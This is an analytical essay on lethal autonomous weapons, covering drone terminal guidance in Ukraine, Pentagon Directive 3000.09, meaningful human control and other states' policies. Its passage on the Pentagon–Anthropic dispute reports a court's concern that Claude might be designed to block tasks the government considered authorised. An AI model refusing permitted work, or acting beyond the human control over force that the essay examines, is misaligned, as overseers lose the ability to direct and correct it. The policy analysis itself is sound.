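A weapon that can recognise its target can correct for errors in the target's reported position, which better steering cannot do. With a suitable sensor, it could find the launcher even if analysts had its position wrong by 30 metres, and so could carry a smaller warhead. The American paper cites a guided bomb of about 200 pounds that can search for, classify and prioritise targets, and a missile intended to deliver a 10-pound warhead within a metre of its target.

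Recognition works best when the target looks different from everything around it and is a military objective by its nature. A tank or an air-defence radar meets both conditions in many places. Schmitt and Thurnher write that sensors can measure size, shape, speed, material, type of engine, sound and radio emissions. These measurements would not have saved the Razzo family, because the mistake was about what went on inside the two houses. When an object is a target because of its use, a machine needs the same intelligence that people lacked in that strike.

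### Flying on without a radio link

Schmitt and Thurnher expected military necessity to push operators out of the loop, partly because an enemy can jam the link between an operator and an unmanned aircraft. The war in Ukraine has since tested this claim on a large scale.

Both sides there use small explosive drones that a pilot steers by live video. The signal often fails in the last part of the flight, because jammers are strongest near the things they protect and the ground blocks the radio as the drone descends. Terminal guidance is software that takes over at this point. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still clear, the drone's computer tracks it from frame to frame, and the drone steers itself into the vehicle even if the link fails.

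Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. A unit could then destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. A reduction of that size is plausible, because by the formula used earlier for bombs, a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit requires 15 drones at a 15 per cent success rate but only two at 75 per cent.

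This is the strongest field evidence that autonomy saves munitions, but it is limited evidence for the humanitarian argument. The estimate counts successful attacks and gives no figure for civilian harm. Because the pilot has selected the target, the drone is also only semi-autonomous under the American definitions. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, considered two drones with more autonomous functions, Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher, and found it unclear whether either side had used them without human supervision.

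Terminal guidance also conflicts with the promise that someone can stop an attack. If the pilot marks a truck and loses the video feed, and a family then walks up to the truck, the drone will continue its attack because the software is designed to work without the pilot. Both armies also counter jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable. The cable limits range and can snag, but the pilot can see the target until impact and can still turn the drone away.

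### What to compare the machine with

Anyone who claims that machines would do better than people must specify which machine, which people and which task. Trabucco and Heller, two legal scholars sympathetic to the claim, complain that nobody has made the comparison systematically. They propose listing the mental tasks that a legal rule demands, measuring how well soldiers and machines now perform each task, estimating how much both could improve, and using the results to work out where soldiers or machines would do better.

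One example is a group of women cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. An attacker must recognise civilian clothes, notice that no one is wearing fighters' insignia, see that the women are cutting grass and not digging trenches, and tell a sickle from a rifle. Soldiers could fail at any of these. In experiments, people who held a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. Soldiers also identify targets less reliably when they are tired or doing two things at once. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles that were lost.

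These numbers show that people make serious mistakes under fire, but there are no comparable results for machines. Trabucco and Heller accept that the question remains open and conclude only that machines might eventually do better. The comparison also depends on which humans the machine is measured against. A gunner who has not slept is a fair comparison for a robot in a firefight, but a poor one for a weapon that would replace a planned strike, where a staff may have had weeks to examine the target.

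Schmitt and Thurnher read the existing legal rule on precautions to mean that a force may use an autonomous weapon only if no other readily available system could achieve the objective with less harm to civilians. They argue that a ban could therefore lead to more deaths, because a commander who could not use a more discriminating autonomous weapon might lawfully use a cruder weapon instead.

That follows only if the commander would have attacked without autonomous weapons, and heavy jamming might have prevented him. Suppose that 20 out of 100 piloted drones get through and one of those 20 hits civilians by mistake, an error rate of 5 per cent. If 75 out of 100 autonomous drones get through with an error rate of only 2 per cent, they hit civilians by mistake 1.5 times on average.

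| | Piloted drones, 100 launched | Autonomous drones, 100 launched | Autonomous drones, 26 launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones that get through | 20 | 75 | 19.5 |
| Correct targets hit | 19 | 73.5 | 19.1 |
| Mistaken strikes on civilians | 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

All the figures are invented. If the commander wants 19 targets destroyed and stops there, the autonomous drones more than halve the number of mistakes. If he launches all 100, they make fewer mistakes per attack but hit civilians more often in total. Supporters tend to assume the first case, but whether it holds depends on how commanders behave, which testing the weapon cannot show.

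### Context and surrender

Many objections concern what machines cannot yet do. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whose position Trabucco and Heller summarise, argues that sensors can detect that something is human but not much else, that there is no definition of a civilian that programmers could turn into code, and that the common sense needed on a battlefield may not be computable.

Schmitt and Thurnher answer that some battlefields contain no civilians. Even a weapon that could not tell a soldier from a civilian might be lawful if a force used it against a tank formation in a remote desert, or launched it from a warship far from shipping routes, provided it could not stray elsewhere. Supporters also expect the technology to improve. *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from the American research institute CNAS, argues that a case for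 a ban based on today's technology loses its basis if the technology improves.

Even in an empty desert, a tank crew may climb out with their hands up, and from that moment the law protects them. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots, but people were operating those machines and could see the soldiers give up. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise surrender on its own, even in smoke or at night, and even from wounded soldiers who might not be able to raise their arms. Schmitt and Thurnher conceded in 2013 that software for reading gestures and intentions was at an early stage. Better recognition could answer this objection, and testers could measure the improvement.

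Proportionality is more difficult, because there is no agreed right answer to test against. Schmitt and Thurnher doubt that machines will soon be able to judge military advantage. They suggest that a person could set a limit in advance, and they consider one civilian for an enemy tank generally reasonable in intense fighting. The commander would adjust the limit or keep the weapon out of places where the limit did not fit. American targeting doctrine, however, bars decisions made solely by a numeric process where civilian lives are at stake. Schmitt and Thurnher would reply that a human made the judgement when he chose the number and launched the weapon. That answer is good for a short flight over known ground, but it becomes weaker as the weapon flies for longer and meets things that its commander did not foresee.

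### One fault in every copy

An autonomous weapon could be better than a soldier on average and still be more dangerous. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) assumes that the weapons normally work and comply with the law, and asks what happens when they fail. He measures "damage potential", the harm a system could do before a person can correct it, which depends on how hazardous the task is and how long correction takes. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can refuse the next engagement, but a faulty autonomous weapon could, in the worst case, keep firing until it ran out of ammunition.

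Weapons of the same type also share their software, so they share its flaws. Suppose 100 soldiers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misidentifying a certain kind of vehicle. On average one will make the mistake, and the chance that ten or more will is less than one in a million. Now suppose 100 identical machines have a 1 per cent chance of all misidentifying it because of some unforeseen condition, such as a new paint scheme or a reflection off snow. The average is still one mistake, but there is a 1 per cent chance of 100 mistakes at once, possibly before anyone knows that something is wrong.

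Soldiers are not fully independent, since they share training and may all receive the same false report, but they notice different things, and one of them may object. Scharre calls machines brittle because they follow their programming even when it no longer suits the situation. An enemy can also look for flaws by hacking the weapons or learning what deceives them. Scharre is particularly concerned about mass fratricide, in which many weapons attack their own side. There was a small warning of this in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft.

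Schmitt and Thurnher reply that every weapon since the catapult has malfunctioned, and that hackers can also take over remotely piloted aircraft. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from CNA, another American research institute, rates the risk from commonly voiced concerns as low, because forces use weapons within a larger process that has other safeguards. This is reassuring for a few weapons on a short mission with people watching, but less so for a large number released together beyond radio range, because most of those safeguards then operate only before launch.

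Better testing makes such a failure less likely, but Scharre argues that testing cannot rule it out, because a complex system can interact with its surroundings in more ways than anyone can test. Commanders can limit the consequences more reliably by releasing fewer weapons at a time, restricting their area and flight time, and mixing types that run different software, though each measure reduces the military advantage. Scharre prefers to combine automation with human judgement wherever possible.

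### Whether people may delegate killing

The last objection would remain even if the machines never made a mistake. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a decision to kill is legitimate only if a human has considered the reasons for it, much as a court must hear a case before it passes sentence. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on extrajudicial killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that letting machines decide whom to kill might be wrong in itself. Human Rights Watch connects this view to the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies.

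Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz (2023) dispute Arkin's premise that killing without emotion is an improvement. They argue that some of history's worst atrocities were systematic and dispassionate, and that autonomous weapons encourage people to devalue those they target and weaken the moral agency of those who kill. Part of their argument is a prediction about how forces will behave, which evidence could in principle support or refute, but evidence that the weapon makes fewer errors would not do either.

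Trabucco and Heller respond that if machines came to comply with the law better than soldiers, a ban would "prefer more death to less death" merely because humans did the killing. This is persuasive if only the number of deaths matters, but the law of war has never been based entirely on that number. It forbids killing prisoners even when killing them would shorten a war and save lives, and few people think that rule is unethical.

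A better reply to the dignity objection is that ordinary weapons already kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it, and a naval mine sinks whichever ship passes. To explain why an autonomous weapon is worse, defenders of the objection can say that the gunner's commander at least considered that trench on that day, while the commander of an autonomous weapon may have considered only a type of target and an area on a map. The disagreement is then about how specific a human decision must be, which leaves room for intermediate positions. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics admit, but that something about it remains ethically wrong. His concern is respect for the people targeted, so it applies much more to a drone that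 hunts infantry than to a gun that shoots down mortar shells.

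## What United States policy requires of human judgement

American policy does not define how specific a human decision to use force must be. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive sets a general standard for designing weapons, requires testing and legal review, and requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons, but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

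### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design to use in combat. It applies to lethal and non-lethal weapons, and to non-kinetic force, such as jamming, as well as explosives. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, mines, and munitions that an operator steers to the target by wire or laser. It also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", a group that includes most targeting software.

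The exclusions have little to do with how much a person decides. They cover both wire-guided missiles, for which an operator makes every choice until impact, and mines, which explode under whoever steps on them. Separate treaties and policies govern mines.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The central rule is that developers must design each weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "target selection", but not this phrase. In 2016, as Tan recounts, American diplomats called the vagueness deliberate because the right level changes with a weapon's operating environment. It also depends on what the weapon does, how much time is available to engage, and how the weapon might fail.

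The standard is flexible for a good reason. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and the ship could be sunk if a person had to approve every shot. Requiring approval would be much less of a problem for a weapon that searches a town for an hour. But because the standard sets no minimum, an outsider can hardly ever show that a weapon fails to meet it. Campaigners prefer the stricter standard of meaningful human control.

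The wording allows the human judgement to come well before the attack. It requires judgement over "the use of force", which is broader than the choice of a target, and either a commander or an operator can exercise that judgement. A commander who decides which type of vehicle to attack, in which valley and for how long has exercised judgement over the use of force, even if nobody sees the vehicle that the weapon hits.

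The directive's procedure for approving autonomous weapons confirms that the directive does not require a human in the loop. If the standard required a person to choose each target, no autonomous weapon could meet it, and the procedure would serve no purpose.

The policy also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement. Controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off. Although these provisions help an operator who is monitoring the weapon, they do not require an operator to monitor it.

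### Limits on time and area

A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further instructions from the operator.

Suppose a commander sends a munition to search a five-kilometre square for 30 minutes. If it finds nothing in that time, it must stop searching. If wind carries it over the boundary, it must break off or request instructions, and if the enemy is jamming its radio, it can only break off.

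The directive sets no maximum for either limit. A weapon that searched a whole province for a week would comply with this provision if the commander intended it to. The reviewing officials and the commander have to decide how long a search may last.

### Testing and acceptable failure

Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. They must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated and show that they can quickly reprogram any AI in the weapon. If they change the software after the first round of operational tests, they must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features.

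The directive's main purpose is to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Developers must reduce the risk to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The glossary sensibly adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for setting minimum thresholds.

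The services must also monitor weapons in use, in case changes to the software or surroundings call for more tests. The recent Government Accountability Office review raises doubts about whether they will. Three of the ten officials surveyed did not know if anyone would continuously monitor their AI projects after deployment, KJZZ reported. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff its responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The ten projects included tools that are not weapons, so the survey does not measure compliance with the directive. However, the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the same responsible-AI strategy.

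### Two approvals by senior officials

An autonomous weapon that fits no exemption needs approval before formal development begins and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second.

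Before development, these officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps engagements within limits of time and area, accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target, and reduces the likelihood and consequences of failure. They also check the plans for testing and for following the Pentagon's ethical principles on AI.

Before a weapon is fielded, reviewing officials look for evidence that it works as planned. Tests must have shown that trained people can exercise judgement with the real controls, and that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. A system for monitoring the weapon must also be in place.

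Much research can take place before the first approval. In a large programme, formal development begins only at "Milestone B", after engineers have worked on the technology and reduced its main risks. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work and "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

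An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change "substantially". The directive does not define that word. Teaching a munition to recognise one more model of tank might be a minor update, or it might count as a new set of targets. A service that is unsure can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice.

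### The exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft, or staffed installations, against materiel targets in sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against materiel targets
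- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets

All exempt weapons must still meet the design standard and pass tests and a legal review. Under the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, a machine may fire to protect another machine without an operator's approval. This is in tension with Arkin's argument that a machine can hold its fire because nobody dies if it is lost.

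In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of any of the four officials who conduct them. The waiver does not cover the design standard, the testing rules or the services' own duty to obtain a legal review. But the directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers or require the Pentagon to disclose them to the public.

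Congress has added reporting duties that inform its defence committees but give them no veto. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the committees of changes to the directive. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for 2026 requires notice of waivers.

### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. The directive requires the services to have lawyers check every planned purchase or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon against domestic and international law, especially the law of war. For a weapon that needs senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before development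 and a full one before fielding.

The lawyers assess a weapon and its intended use, so they cannot determine in advance whether a particular attack will be proportionate. They could approve an undiscriminating weapon for the remote desert that Schmitt and Thurnher describe, but using it in a town would still be illegal. The commander who launches the attack has to recognise the difference between the two settings.

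### Three systems in the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior approval. Three examples give different results:

- a gun on a crewed warship that fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor supervises
- a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack, programmed to attack any tank of a certain model
- software that combines sensor data and sends an officer a ranked list of targets

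| | Ship's gun | Loitering munition | Targeting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a weapon system? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it only semi-autonomous, or already approved? | No | No | Not applicable |
| Is it a supervised defence against materiel targets? | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? | Not applicable | No | Not applicable |
| Senior approval | None | Twice | None |
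| Design standard and testing under the directive | Yes | Yes | No |

The gun's exemption depends on how the navy intends to use it. If the navy wanted the same gun to seek out and attack small boats on patrol, it would need both approvals. The exemption also covers only "materiel" targets, a term that the directive relies on the Pentagon's general dictionary to define. An approaching aircraft is an object with people inside, like the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down.

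For the loitering munition, the officials would have to decide whether choosing a model of tank, an area and a time is enough human judgement. They could refuse approval, but the directive does not require them to. Tan reads the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though he notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. The text would allow such a weapon if it passed both reviews.

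A version that could attack only a tank column an operator had selected would be semi-autonomous and need no senior approval. Tan gives an example of how unstable that classification can be. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the operator's selection of "a particular formation" becomes permission to attack tanks that nobody has identified.

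The flow chart does not apply to the targeting software, so the directive does not require anyone to test whether the software's rankings are accurate or check that the officer has time to question them. If the same program were part of a weapon and pointed out targets to a gunner, it would have to meet the directive's rules on design and testing. Software that sends firing orders to weapons elsewhere is harder to classify because the directive does not specify whether such software is part of a weapon system.

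### The proposal to treat software as a weapon

In July 2026, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed a way to close this gap. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the existing definition of an autonomous weapon already depends on what a system does, and that officials wrongly apply it only to the drone or missile that delivers force. They would extend it to any software that commands weapons and, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

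Bondar and Mande's main evidence comes from Ukraine, where a strike with one small drone typically takes three to six people. Armies cannot direct thousands of drones that way, so Bondar and Mande expect software to take over assigning targets and deciding when to strike. If it does, a review of the drone alone would miss the software that makes those decisions.

They aim to speed up autonomous warfare. They warn that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" and learning from every engagement, but they also write that nobody has fielded a drone that is fully autonomous from start to finish. That weakens their argument for urgency, but not their argument about where the decision is made.

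One of the proposal's three weaknesses is its unclear scope. The formal definition would exclude a program that ranks targets for an officer to approve, although such a program can shape a whole campaign. Elsewhere, CSIS would include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which might cover software that plans fuel deliveries.

The workload is another problem. Engineers may change targeting software every few weeks, and each substantial change to an algorithm would need two more rounds of approval. Three senior officials would either delay the updates, including those that fix errors, or approve them without much scrutiny.

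The new definition may also be unnecessary for the most dangerous case, in which a program orders a missile to fire and no person intervenes. The program and the missile together already select and engage a target, so the Pentagon could state that the current definition covers the combination. Tan prefers clarifying the existing definitions in this way to replacing them, and he too wants the directive to address AI in the steps before a weapon fires.

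The case for covering software that gives orders to weapons is strong. For software that only advises, rules on testing and on how much time officers have for review would probably do more good than requiring three officials' signatures.

### The unpublished targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a new edition of *Joint Publication 3-60* in April 2026. It is unclassified but not public, so what is known about it comes from Bloomberg News, whose reporters reviewed the changes. The public edition dates from 2018 and is at least two versions behind, since there was also a revision in September 2024.

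A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop". It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It also says the speed of war and enemy advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The new edition also warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. An appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use. The edition also adds material on reducing civilian harm, which the Joint Staff attributes to a review lasting several years. It appeared weeks after the Pentagon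 announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

The chapter is a forecast, and doctrine cannot authorise a weapon, so any system of the kind the chapter describes would still have to meet the directive's requirements. But doctrine influences what the services train for and ask industry to build, and the forecast may therefore help bring such systems about.

When Bloomberg News asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the 2018 doctrine contains such a promise, and the official did not define "critical". Taken literally, the statement is also hard to reconcile with the directive's exemptions for defensive weapons that fire by themselves, unless the Pentagon does not regard those weapons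 as AI or their shots as critical decisions. The official's statement describes present practice, which officials could change without breaking any published rule.

### The order to update the directive

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) is a presidential memorandum of 5 June, known as NSPM-11. It gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and it requires a review every year after that.

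As of 4 December 2026, the January 2023 edition was the latest public statement of the policy. The Pentagon may have issued an update privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but there is no public evidence of that.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the update may contain. It mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, and it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". The update must respect the chain of command and follow four principles, one of which is that AI systems should be reliable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed", a definition that a human on the loop would satisfy.

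The memorandum criticises rival states for using autonomous technology with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", but it neither requires the new directive to keep the standard of appropriate levels of human judgment nor orders the Pentagon to drop that standard.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute has tested whether a supplier can demand more human involvement than Pentagon policy does. Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that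 humans should make the final decision to use force.

The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop, but a contract would have made that promise binding. Under the directive, a fully autonomous weapon can be lawful and can win approval, so "all lawful uses" would include it. The Pentagon argues that elected and appointed officials should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and that a supplier able to restrict it could fail troops during an operation. NSPM-11 later made this general policy by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on.

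After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the government bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work. He made two designations, each under a different statute, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation invalid and ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

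On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges did not question the company's intentions, but wrote that the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

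Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would discourage companies from building in safeguards. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, it was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

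The litigation concerns the government's power over its suppliers, so neither court had to decide whether a person must make the final decision to attack. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave the Pentagon's rules for its own weapons unchanged.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. A four-star officer would lead it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo, dated 30 November, sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operations and sets out a plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January.

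The command does not exist yet, and accounts differ on what it needs from Congress. Vincent reports that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. It also says that the Senate would have to confirm the commander and that the planned budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Support in this year's defence bill looks tenuous, according to the headline of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Under the memo's plan, the defence secretary will delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

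Directive 3000.09 would bind the new command because it applies to every combatant command, but testing could become a problem. The Pentagon's director of operational testing must judge whether the weapons that office oversees have met the standards in the directive. The Senate committee's version of the defence bill would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests, so an organisation under pressure to field autonomous weapons quickly would also help to judge whether they were ready.

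## What other states and the treaty talks require

Most governments with modern armed forces promise that people will stay in control of weapons, but they differ widely on which weapons they would permit. They would disagree, for example, about a loitering munition that a commander releases for an hour over an area of open country, five kilometres by five, to attack any tank of one model. No person chooses the individual tank or approves the strike.

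### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in a critique of British policy. The group argued that hardly anyone would accept a machine that applies force with no human control. It also argued that a person who presses a button whenever a screen lights up, without knowing what is happening, does not really control the weapon, and it used the word "meaningful" to exclude such cases.

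Richard Moyes of Article 36 set out requirements for human control in a 2016 paper for the Geneva talks. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings, and enough time to act or intervene. Someone must also answer for the result. Article 36 wanted this control over each individual attack, so the strength of the requirement depends on how much fighting counts as one attack. A commander who describes a week's search of a province as a single attack complies only nominally.

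The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a more exact form in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They borrowed from a theory of free will, under which people are responsible for an act if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a bus full of children had stopped beside the tank, would the munition have held off?
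- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon in flight. A landmine fails the tracking condition because it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. A piloted drone can fail the tracing condition if its pilot does not understand the software that marks targets on the screen.

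Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaigners, told the Geneva talks in March that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control over weapons.

### One munition for one hour

The American directive would allow the munition if it passed both senior reviews. Any trained commander could then launch it within the limits of the law and his orders.

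Forty minutes into the search, a tank crew might climb out with their hands up, or a bus might pull in beside the tank. The commander would call off the attack if he knew, but a munition whose seeker measures only shape and heat would carry on. It therefore does not respond to his reasons as the tracking condition requires. He could ask for a better seeker or launch only where such events are very unlikely.

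The time and area he chooses have a large effect on that likelihood. Suppose that somewhere in the square a civilian vehicle stops close to one of these tanks once every five hours on average, and that these events are independent of one another. The chance of at least one during a search of t hours is

1 − e^(−t/5)

That comes to about 3 per cent for ten minutes, 18 per cent for an hour and 99 per cent for a day. Doubling the sides of the square quadruples its area and, if traffic is equally dense, raises the chance in one hour to 55 per cent. In the original square, the commander would have to end the search after 15 minutes to keep the chance below 5 per cent. The traffic figure is invented, and a real commander would often have to guess it.

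Tracing could fail even in an empty square if nobody involved understands what the weapon will do there. For example, the engineers may know that snow makes the seeker confuse the tank with a recovery vehicle, while the commander knows that it snowed overnight but not that snow causes this error.

Meaningful human control therefore allows some uses of the munition but forbids many of the launches that the directive would leave to the commander's discretion. American diplomats have objected that "meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate". They are right about the adjectives, but an outsider can at least check the two conditions by testing the seeker against buses and surrendering crews and by asking the commander what he knew about the seeker.

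### National definitions and the weapons they leave out

China describes the weapons it would ban so narrowly that it is hard to think of a real example. Its working papers for the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022 list five features of an unacceptable system: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns beyond what people expect. The usual reading is that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. The loitering munition would therefore be acceptable as long as someone could recall it, even if its seeker were very poor. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already illegal, so a ban in these terms would add almost nothing to existing law.

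France has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons but intends to use lethal weapons with some autonomous functions. As its defence ethics committee explained in 2021, a fully autonomous weapon can change its own operating rules and go beyond the framework that commanders have set. A partly autonomous one may identify and engage targets, but commanders set its objectives and limits and remain responsible for it. The munition would probably count as partly autonomous because it stays inside the square and searches for the tank it was programmed to find. The French policy excludes a weapon that learned during the flight to attack fuel lorries as well.

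The United Kingdom requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, this involvement can be real-time supervision or control through limits people set beforehand, so the policy could permit the munition. The ministry's directive on AI, JSP 936 (2024), tells project teams how to apply the policy. It covers AI throughout defence, including software that only advises, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. JSP 936 requires teams to assess ethical risks and defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, but it does not ban any class of weapon.

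The British government has also said it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. This assurance is hard to check without a definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2023 a House of Lords committee complained that the government had no working definition and recommended adopting one.

Russia opposes any new rules. At a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026, its delegate called human control important for compliance with the law but wanted states to decide its "specific forms and methods", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Each state would then set its own standard for control, so no launch of the munition could break an international one.

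Israel told the same meeting that it was ready to continue discussions and stressed that the experts' work left open what form an agreement might take. Its earlier statements in Geneva referred to appropriate human judgement, as the American directive does. The software that Israeli forces used to find targets in Gaza falls outside these talks because it recommends targets to people.

In 2021 the NATO allies adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The responsibility principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the American wording. For the munition, the principles would require testing, records and, where feasible,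 an abort function, but they would not rule out letting it choose a tank as its target.

### Policy and the weapons in service

Armed forces have owned weapons much like this munition for decades. Israel Aerospace Industries developed one of them, the Harpy. An operator decides where to send it, and it circles over the area, detects radar signals and dives on the source. China bought the Harpy in the 1990s, and the ban China has proposed would not cover it, even though it selects its own targets.

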